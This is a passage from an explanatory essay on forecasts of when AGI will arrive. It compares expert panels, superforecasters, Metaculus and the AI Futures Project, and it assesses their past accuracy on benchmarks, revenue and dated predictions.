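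A conditional date also makes sceptics look moderate. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving this century can still answer 2060 to the second part of the question, because that answer covers only the futures in which AGI does arrive this century. That date would look like mild disagreement with the panel, although she gives AGI only a 15% chance of arriving by then.

### What would count on Metaculus

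Metaculus has two questions about general AI, both from 2020. The easier is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). It requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, and to work out what deliberately ambiguous pronouns refer to. The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

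The harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). A system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it. It needs the general robotic ability to, for example, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

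Neither question assumes that the system arrives before 2100. In August 2025, Metaculus users put 1.4% of their combined probability on the harder milestone arriving after 2199, so its median is nearly unconditional. Here are the late October 2026 figures beside the panel's.

| Milestone | Condition | Who answers | 25% by | Median year | 75% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel's AGI | Agreed before 2100 | Median expert | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
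| Panel's AGI | None (calculated) | Median expert | 2042 | 2057 | About 2091 |
| Panel's AGI | Agreed before 2100 | Median superforecaster | not given | 2047 | not given |
| Weakly general AI | None | Metaculus community forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| General AI | None | Metaculus community forecast | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 |

The two community forecasts combine entries from about 1,800 and 1,900 people, with more weight on recent entries. Anyone can take part, so these users are neither a sample of AI experts nor a hand-picked group.

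The lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, about a month before the date of these figures. This may be partly because some users haven't updated their forecasts. But the question also requires somebody to test and announce the system, so the date is partly a forecast of when someone will run the test. A user can reasonably think that a machine with the abilities already exists but that nobody has yet tested it on the Atari game.

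The community dates also shift over time. For weakly general AI, the median was October 2027 in October 2025, June 2028 in June 2026, and September 2027 by late October 2026. Over the same year, the median for the harder milestone moved from June 2033 to February 2033, then to November 2030. Omitting the month in which users made their forecasts can by itself make a comparison wrong by two years.

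### Which gaps survive matching

The cleanest comparison is between the panel's experts and its superforecasters, who answered the same question in the same weeks. A difference in definition therefore can't explain why the experts gave 2050 and the superforecasters 2047. That three-year gap is small next to the 26-year range that the median expert gives a 50% chance of containing the date. The superforecasters also gave an earlier date on the narrower question of when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the 2025 rounds, however, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts overall, so their earlier dates are a recent development and may not reflect a stable difference between the two groups.

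The panel's published median for AGI and Metaculus's for general AI differ by about 20 years. Removing the panel's "before 2100" condition widens the gap to about 27 years. Matching the dates of the forecasts then narrows it to about 24, since Metaculus's median was February 2033 in late June, six weeks after the panel's survey closed.

Accounting for robotics makes the disagreement larger still. The panel's definition excludes physical work, while Metaculus requires a system with working robotic skills. If Metaculus users expect robotics to be the last requirement met, they would give an earlier date without it, which would be even further from the panel's.

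The other differences in definition narrow the gap. The exam and programming problems in the Metaculus question cover much less than the panel's definition, which requires 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation. One occupation where AI falls short can delay the panel's AGI for years, and the system also has to outperform a professional near the top of the field. Then a company has to sell it at a tolerable price, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies.

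These requirements would have to explain why the Metaculus forecast in June gave general AI a 75% chance by mid-2041, while the panel's unconditional curve gives AGI as the panel defines it about 24%. Anyone who accepts both numbers must believe that if a machine passes all the Metaculus tests by mid-2041, there is at most about a one in three chance (24 divided by 75) that the panel will have recognised AGI by then. That view is coherent but strong, because in most of those futures the machine would already have existed for several years.

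The experts' median of 2030 for the eight-hour software tasks suggests that they expect most of the delay to fall between doing bounded tasks well and outdoing good professionals everywhere, rather than expecting slow progress on everything. But the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave HLMI even odds by 2042, although HLMI includes physical tasks and has to undercut human labour on cost, so a demanding definition doesn't by itself push a date into the 2050s. The definitions therefore probably explain a good part of the 24 years, and a real difference of opinion probably explains some of the rest. Nobody can say how much each explains until both groups answer the same question.

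### When a share of votes became a probability

The institute's first survey shows how a small change in a question can change what the answers mean. It described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a major prize and compresses years of research into weeks or days. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match to reality, and the "slow" one a 28% chance. The 23% figure was easy to quote against the leaders of AI companies, some of whom predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

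But the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), by Yarrow Bouchard, compares this to an election. A prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean they have a 55% chance of winning. If the polls are reliable, the chance could be far higher.

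The blogger titotal then worked through what a careful respondent should have answered. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, because people will judge the same world differently. The institute's scoring rule penalises squared error, so her best answer is her average expectation, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Under a rule that penalised absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely, so neither rule would lead her to report her 23% probability of rapid progress.

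Running the calculation backwards shows how little we can infer from the published 23%. The last column below gives the probability that a respondent who reasoned this way and answered 23% would have assigned to rapid progress.

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
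| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Many respondents probably did not reason this way. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and titotal reports that at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Anyone who simply gave their own probability of rapid progress answered the question that the paper seemed to report. The 23% is therefore probably an average of answers to different questions, and no later analysis can separate them.

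By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute still defended the design, partly because nobody can score a forecast about "rapid progress" without a rule for deciding whether it happened, and a later vote of the panel provides one. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, added that its five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so this one question has little effect on them. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is. It seems right, as titotal suggests, to ask for that probability directly and add a separate question that the institute can score.

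Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the "slow" one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected much less had no lower option. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower futures too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both points can be true, but they mean that the 28% for "slow" combines people who expect steady gains with people who expect almost none, so a forecaster who expects AI to arrive late can't treat it as the share of experts who agree.

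The spring 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this because the answer is the probability that more than half of the panel would agree. It is still a forecast about the panel as well as about AI. If an expert gives AGI an 89% chance before 2100, and gives the panel a 90% chance of recognising it in time, the right answer is about 80%. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so for most of the century this is also a forecast of what a hypothetical panel would say.

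### Checking whether an estimate really differs

A forecaster can test an apparent disagreement in five steps:

1. Read the full published question, including any cost limit and the rule for deciding that the milestone has arrived, and forecast that milestone instead of a preferred one.
2. Put both forecasts on the same condition. To remove a condition such as "before 2100", multiply by the probability that it holds. To add it, divide by that probability.
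3. Compare the same statistic, such as a median with a median, and find out how the group's answers were combined.
4. Use forecasts from about the same month, or name the later event that explains the difference.
5. Compare the two probabilities for a single year as well as the two median years.

Farid, an invented forecaster, expects AI to do ordinary office work as well as an average employee by 2035, which looks 15 years earlier than the panel's 2050. Asked about the panel's own milestone, he gives a median of 2040, so the difference in definition accounts for five of those years. But the panel's 2050 is conditional and his 2040 is not. The panel's unconditional date is 2057, which makes the gap 17 years. He puts the probability of AGI by 2040 at 50% and the panel puts it at about 22%, a large disagreement however the gap is measured.

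Greta's forecast already uses the panel's milestone. Her median is 2070, and she gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2100. The panel's median of 2050 assumes arrival before 2100. Under the same assumption, her median is 2055, the year her curve reaches 32.5% (half of 65%), so the difference is five years. Without that assumption, the panel's median is 2057, 13 years before hers, and she gives AGI about a 35% chance of arriving by then. She disagrees with the panel less than Farid does, although her published date is further from 2050 than his.

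## How accurate experts and forecasters have been on AI so far

Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmark scores. Those recruited in 2022 expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters expected even slower progress, and the 2026 panel seems to be making the same mistake. Farid, whose median date for the panel's own milestone is 2040, could cite this record to defend his date. But people with much earlier arrival dates have also made mistakes, sometimes by overestimating progress, and those who forecast next year's test scores well disagree about when HLMI will arrive.

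### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

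The best-known miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Experts expected AI to win gold in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and to three benchmark results.

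| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four results were better than forecasters in either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off every time. A single event happening after forecasters gave it a 25% chance would not reflect badly on them, but four misses in the same direction are more concerning.

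Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters made up for their weaker AI forecasts on other topics, such as climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and experts expected more. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may understand AI better, or they may expect a lot from whatever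 field they work in, and four AI questions are too few to tell which.

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The typical individual beat neither. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm but not that it beat the trend algorithm. Members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

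An earlier contest on AI produced a similar ranking. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on tests such as MATH came out at the extreme high end of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. The superforecasters, recruited through Hypermind, were furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were best calibrated, though Steinhardt was grading a contest he had entered. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

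### How far one result should shift trust

The last column of the table above contains likelihood ratios. Each is the probability the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability the superforecasters gave to it. A forecaster updates by multiplying her earlier odds by this ratio.

Suppose that before July 2025 a forecaster thought experts and superforecasters were equally likely to be the better guide to AI, which is odds of 1 to 1. After the Olympiad result, the odds are 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, or 79%. If she had started at 3 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters because of their record in earlier tournaments, the odds would now be 3.7 to 3 in favour of the experts, or about 55%.

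If AI had not reached gold by then, the superforecasters would have gained little on the experts. They gave that outcome 97.7% and the experts gave it 91.4%, a ratio of 1.07 to 1. It would take about 20 such results to offset the advantage the experts gain from one gold medal. A source that gives low probabilities to dramatic events can therefore look accurate for many uneventful years and lose that record after a single dramatic event.

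Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1 for the experts, or over 98%. That would be correct only if the four results were independent, and they weren't, since faster progress in language models would raise all of them. At the other extreme, she could treat them as a single result with a typical ratio of 2.8, which takes her from 50% to 74%. The right figure is between the two, probably closer to 74%.

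The calculation only compares two sources, and the better one can still be poor. A third source that had given gold a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by nearly 6 to 1.

The Olympiad result also doesn't show which way an arrival date should move. In the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. A forecaster who weights those dates equally gets an average of 2048.5, and raising the experts' weight to 79% because of the Olympiad makes it about 2049.4. Her date moves slightly later even though both groups had underestimated AI progress, because she gave more weight to the group that underestimated it less.

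### Panel forecasts overtaken within weeks

The panel has already made similar mistakes. One of its questions used METR's 80% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

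The Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. It asked what the longest would be at the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed the public's forecast with more than seven months to go. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by less than 10% in the rest of 2026, after doubling in under three weeks.

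One release produced that doubling, so experts surveyed a month later would have started from a different baseline and probably given higher answers. Still, the result is relevant to the panel's median forecast of 2030 for eight-hour tasks. The horizon has to grow about 2.6-fold to get from 3.1 hours to eight. Even if it doubled only once a year, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

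According to a reader's comment on that page, the score depends on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four previous leaders had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. A model whose true success rate was 20% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six, so luck may account for some of the jump. However, the question resolves on the best score any model achieves, so every new model adds another chance of a lucky result. Panelists should have allowed for that in their forecasts.

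These misses are better evidence about the panel's AGI date than the 2022 results are, because the same panel made both the missed forecasts and the AGI forecast, and in the case of the METR question it made them in the same survey. The panel had already seen modern AI when it gave its AGI date, so unfamiliarity with it can't excuse that date.

### People who expected HLMI by 2030

AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers on AI, ran a survey about 2025 that drew a very different crowd. It recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. (The organisers are not quite consistent about what HLMI meant here. Epoch AI's definition seems to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limits it to cognitive tasks.) Most had some experience of AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI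 published these results:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
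| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this score was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Their forecasts turned out to be about 30 points too low, while those made after the announcement were about 10 points too high, and the errors nearly cancelled in the combined median.

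Epoch AI suspects two causes for the Cybench miss, based on the reasons a few dozen respondents wrote down. Some people went by how hard the test sounded instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability, for fear of scrutiny.

The revenue error is more surprising because the respondents were already very optimistic about AI. Their forecasts were too low partly because the question's $4.7 billion baseline used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, a better baseline was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, while revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Even from the corrected baseline, their growth rates would give at most $19.2 billion.

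Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Many respondents correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold for high by giving meaningful help to people with basic training.

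The *AI 2027* team did well in this contest. Of 413 ranked entrants, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 who had answered before o3. They gained most on Cybench scores, which rose faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern, which moved more slowly. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

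### *AI 2027* against the events of 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues put dated numbers into their AI 2027 scenario so that they could check them later, and they did so in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast each quantity moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The group got an overall result of 58–66%, depending on how it averaged the categories, and settled on roughly 65%.

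The 15 individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors instead chose a method that gives a lower result, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they think is a poorer guide to progress than capabilities are. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. One clear exception was the race between companies, where the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months and the authors now put the real lead at two months at most.

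The individual results vary a great deal. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Whether that forecast counts as accurate therefore depends on whether it is judged by the model or by the published curve.

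The estimate of how much AI speeds up software research was behind pace for a different reason. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had set the starting value too high. It had published the scenario before a randomised trial by METR found that developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. By the project's revised estimates, the speed-up in late 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

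At 65% of the scenario's pace, the climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, whereas *AI 2027* fitted it into 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. That correction is relative to the scenario, which by the time it appeared was somewhat faster than its team's own forecasts. Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Nine months of data are also a weak basis for a lasting correction. The group moved its dates later during 2025, then in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported slightly earlier ones, before the larger move in November.

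Some forecasters who expect AI to arrive early owe their reputations to particular predictions. Much of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from a 2021 blog post about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a collaborator on the AI 2027 scenario, praises the post highly but lists several errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came.

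Some other forecasts of fast progress failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. It also lists Aidan McLau's forecast, made with 60% confidence, that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, though one miss at 60% counts only mildly against him. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

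People tend to hear about forecasters after they have been right. If enough bloggers guess, some will have an impressive post from 2021 whether or not they have any skill. AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because it recorded everyone's answers before the results were known.

### Grading the AI Impacts milestones

The AI Impacts surveys include many dated predictions about narrower tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, proposed using these predictions to test the respondents' accuracy, since many of the milestones were forecast to arrive within the next decade. The paper noted that political experts in a long-running study had predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It argued that AI experts might do better, because technical progress over long periods is often regular even when single breakthroughs are not.

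That decade is now over, and a fair test of the survey has to include every milestone, not just those that machines have reached. Of the milestones forecast for 2035, any that machines have reached by 2026 came early, and any that will come late haven't happened yet, so a list of reached milestones would leave them out. Suppose there are 20 milestones in all, and the respondents gave each a 30% chance of happening by 2026. They then expected about six. If machines have reached 12, progress was faster than the respondents expected, and if machines have reached three, it was slower.

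The framing effects also make accuracy harder to judge. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, two samples of the same pool of researchers answered in different formats and gave very different dates for the full automation of retail sales. It could arrive at a time that shows one group's forecasts were too late and most of the other group's were too early. A critic can therefore make the researchers look too slow or too fast by choosing which format to grade.

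### How often the intervals contained the outcome

Respondents to the AI Digest survey could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast. If they judged their uncertainty well, then over many questions about 80% of the intervals should contain the result. Epoch AI reports how many of the intervals contained it.

| Question | Intervals containing the result | Number of intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
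| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% | 146 |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% | 149 |
| OSWorld | 85.8% | 127 |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% | 132 |
| Public concern | 73.0% | 111 |
| Cybench | 70.0% | 130 |
| Revenue | 57.7% | 111 |

About 77% of all 906 intervals contained the actual outcome, including about 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern. The overall rate looks excellent, but it covers only seven events, and the intervals on any one question tend to hit or miss together. If the three companies had earned $20 billion, the hit rate for revenue would presumably be much higher with the same forecasts. Respondents who gave an interval may also think about uncertainty more carefully than those who didn't.

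A one-year interval for a test score is also much easier to get right than an interval for an arrival date. The forecasters could extrapolate from recent scores, and did best where data were plentiful, but there are no past arrivals of HLMI to extrapolate from. A forecaster with an 80% interval from 2029 to 2085 should therefore treat the 65% figure for real-world outcomes as a warning. She should consider whether she would widen her interval if she expected one in three such intervals to fail, though the figure doesn't show which end to extend.

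### From benchmark errors to arrival dates

A crude way to correct a survey is to scale its forecast by the size of a past forecasting error. In 2022 the tournament's experts expected Olympiad gold in eight years, and it took three. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed that year expected to wait 38 years for HLMI. Shrinking that wait in the same proportion gives about 14 years, or 2036.

This calculation assumes that the remaining work will outpace expectations by as much as Olympiad mathematics did, the most surprising of the four AI results. The surveyed researchers have since moved their date to 2042, probably partly because of the progress that the tournament's experts failed to foresee, so applying the same correction to 2042 would count some of that surprise twice. A smaller correction may still be justified, because the panel's recent forecasts suggest that experts underestimate progress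 on benchmarks even after adjusting.

The AI Futures Project makes a related inference from the AI Digest survey. The survey's respondents had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmark scores, which the Project says would "naively" indicate that HLMI is on track for 2030. The inference is indeed naive, because respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores at least as well, so the same reasoning would show that it is on track for some later year.

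In Epoch AI's data, the two groups' average scores on the benchmark questions were very close. People who gave AI arrival dates of 2030 or earlier averaged −0.014, and people who gave later dates averaged +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

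Epoch AI suggests that the two groups disagree about what benchmarks mean, as Lifland and Erdil do. That is plausible, but Epoch AI did not test whether this explains the survey result. It can't be the whole explanation, because the early group also tended to forecast somewhat higher scores, for instance on FrontierMath. The two groups' errors were about equal.

Likelihood ratios show why such results are weak evidence about whose forecast is better. Suppose Ana, whose median is 2040, gives some benchmark result a 60% chance, and Chloe, whose median is 2060, gives it 50%. If it happens, the ratio is 1.2 to 1 in Ana's favor. Someone who trusted them equally now trusts Ana 55% to 45%, so the result does little to show which date is closer. Questions are more useful when the two would give very different answers, such as 40% and 5%, because a yes would then give a ratio of 8 to 1.

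Questions about real-world effects may come closer to this, and Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on them. The results so far are mixed. Revenue grew much faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, while the speed-up in AI research and OpenAI's valuation fell short of the predictions in *AI 2027*. Forecasters who expect AI to arrive late can fairly say that customers may be paying for tools that help workers but replace few of them. Those who expect it early can reply that customers would not have increased their spending nearly fivefold in a year if AI were good only at tests.

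The 2022 tournament also includes a question much closer to the disputed milestone, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, more than twice the ratio from the Olympiad, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 and barely change the disagreement about 2040 or 2060.

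## The AI Futures Project: grounds for earlier dates than the surveyed experts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put AGI in 2050. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their models and assumptions, so readers can see where a survey respondent would disagree or had not yet seen the evidence.

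### Milestones, medians and a condition

The automated coder is the easiest of the project's milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher must pass the same test for research staff. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. Someone could accept a date of 2028 for the coder and still agree with the surveys about HLMI, which includes physical work.

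The project's dates have moved a lot, in both directions. In December 2025 it adopted a new forecasting model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. By August Kokotajlo gave the superhuman researcher even odds of arriving before 2029, while Lifland's median was about 2030. In November both moved their medians for the researcher to 2027. That change is bigger than a comparison with the April dates suggests, because the April dates were for automating coding, which is easier than automating research.

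The November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster sees a 60% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent it, her unconditional probability is 42%. The condition also makes the forecast harder to grade. If the industry paused, as Lifland and colleagues are urging, nobody could be sure what would have happened otherwise. AI Impacts' HLMI question similarly assumes that science continues without major disruption, so the condition explains little of the gap between the November dates and 2042. It explains more of the gap with the institute's panel, whose AGI question has no such condition.

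### Task length

The AI Futures Project estimated in April that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. It also reduced the 80% horizon it thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

The longest 80% horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is a little over ten doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that in autumn 2029. Requiring three years of work instead of one would add only six months, whereas a doubling time of seven months would add about two and a half years, so the date depends much more on the doubling time than on the target.

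Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is over a year earlier than this simple extrapolation gives. It requires each doubling to take less time than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2028. If each takes 5% less, the date is early 2029. (These percentages are illustrations, not the project's settings.) At 10%, the doubling times of 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on add up to only 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. This could make sense if an AI no longer did worse as tasks got longer, but it shows how much a small assumption about the curve can affect the forecast.

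The project's forecasters say much the same. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed the dispute over superexponential growth among the method's "huge weaknesses", because the competing views can lead to vastly different predictions. They also conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 couldn't have known how quickly horizons would grow over the next two years, and some might have given earlier dates if they had. But a respondent who knows all the figures can still deny that the tests represent real work. Naam, who relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, and so leave out most of what makes real jobs messy. He uses little data from Anthropic, because it has not released figures as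 detailed as OpenAI's. This is a serious gap in his case, since the project's November forecast relies mainly on evidence from Anthropic.

### Coding speed and revenue

Partly because of these weaknesses, the project added two other methods in August. The one it prefers starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and projects when continued doubling will bring this gain to the level expected of an automated coder. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubled every six months, they would work twice as fast as without AI after six months, three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two years.

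This method can handle some exaggeration. If engineers work only 1.25 times as fast today, the gain is half as large and every later date slips by just six months. But if there is no real gain, the method fails, because it works by repeatedly doubling today's gain. METR's trial found that early-2025 tools slowed developers down, which is weak evidence about 2026 but does show that engineers' own impressions need checking. A survey respondent could also accept the whole curve and still reject the conclusion, because a company may still need an engineer who works nine times as fast.

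Second Thoughts, an AI blog, notes that by the project's own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that stage. The blog argues that the overall score of 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark results and data-centre construction, which aren't directly about what AI can do in the real world. The project replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. The project also raised its overall score to about 75% in July 2026. The revenue figures address the general complaint about real-world evidence, but they don't make the forecast of research speed any more accurate.

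The other method added in August uses revenue. Customers can judge whether a system is useful to them, so revenue avoids some of the problems with tests. But a company can double its sales by selling the same model to twice as many people. A respondent who expects AGI in 2050 can therefore accept the revenue figures and still believe that much of the growth comes from adoption, or that it will slow once every office has bought the tools.

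### AI that speeds up AI research

These grounds support a forecast of 2027 only if there is feedback, in which AI helps researchers build better AI sooner, the better AI helps them more, and progress keeps accelerating. A respondent can reject this by arguing that something other than researchers' labour limits progress, such as computing power for experiments or the judgement to choose good ones, which the project calls research taste.

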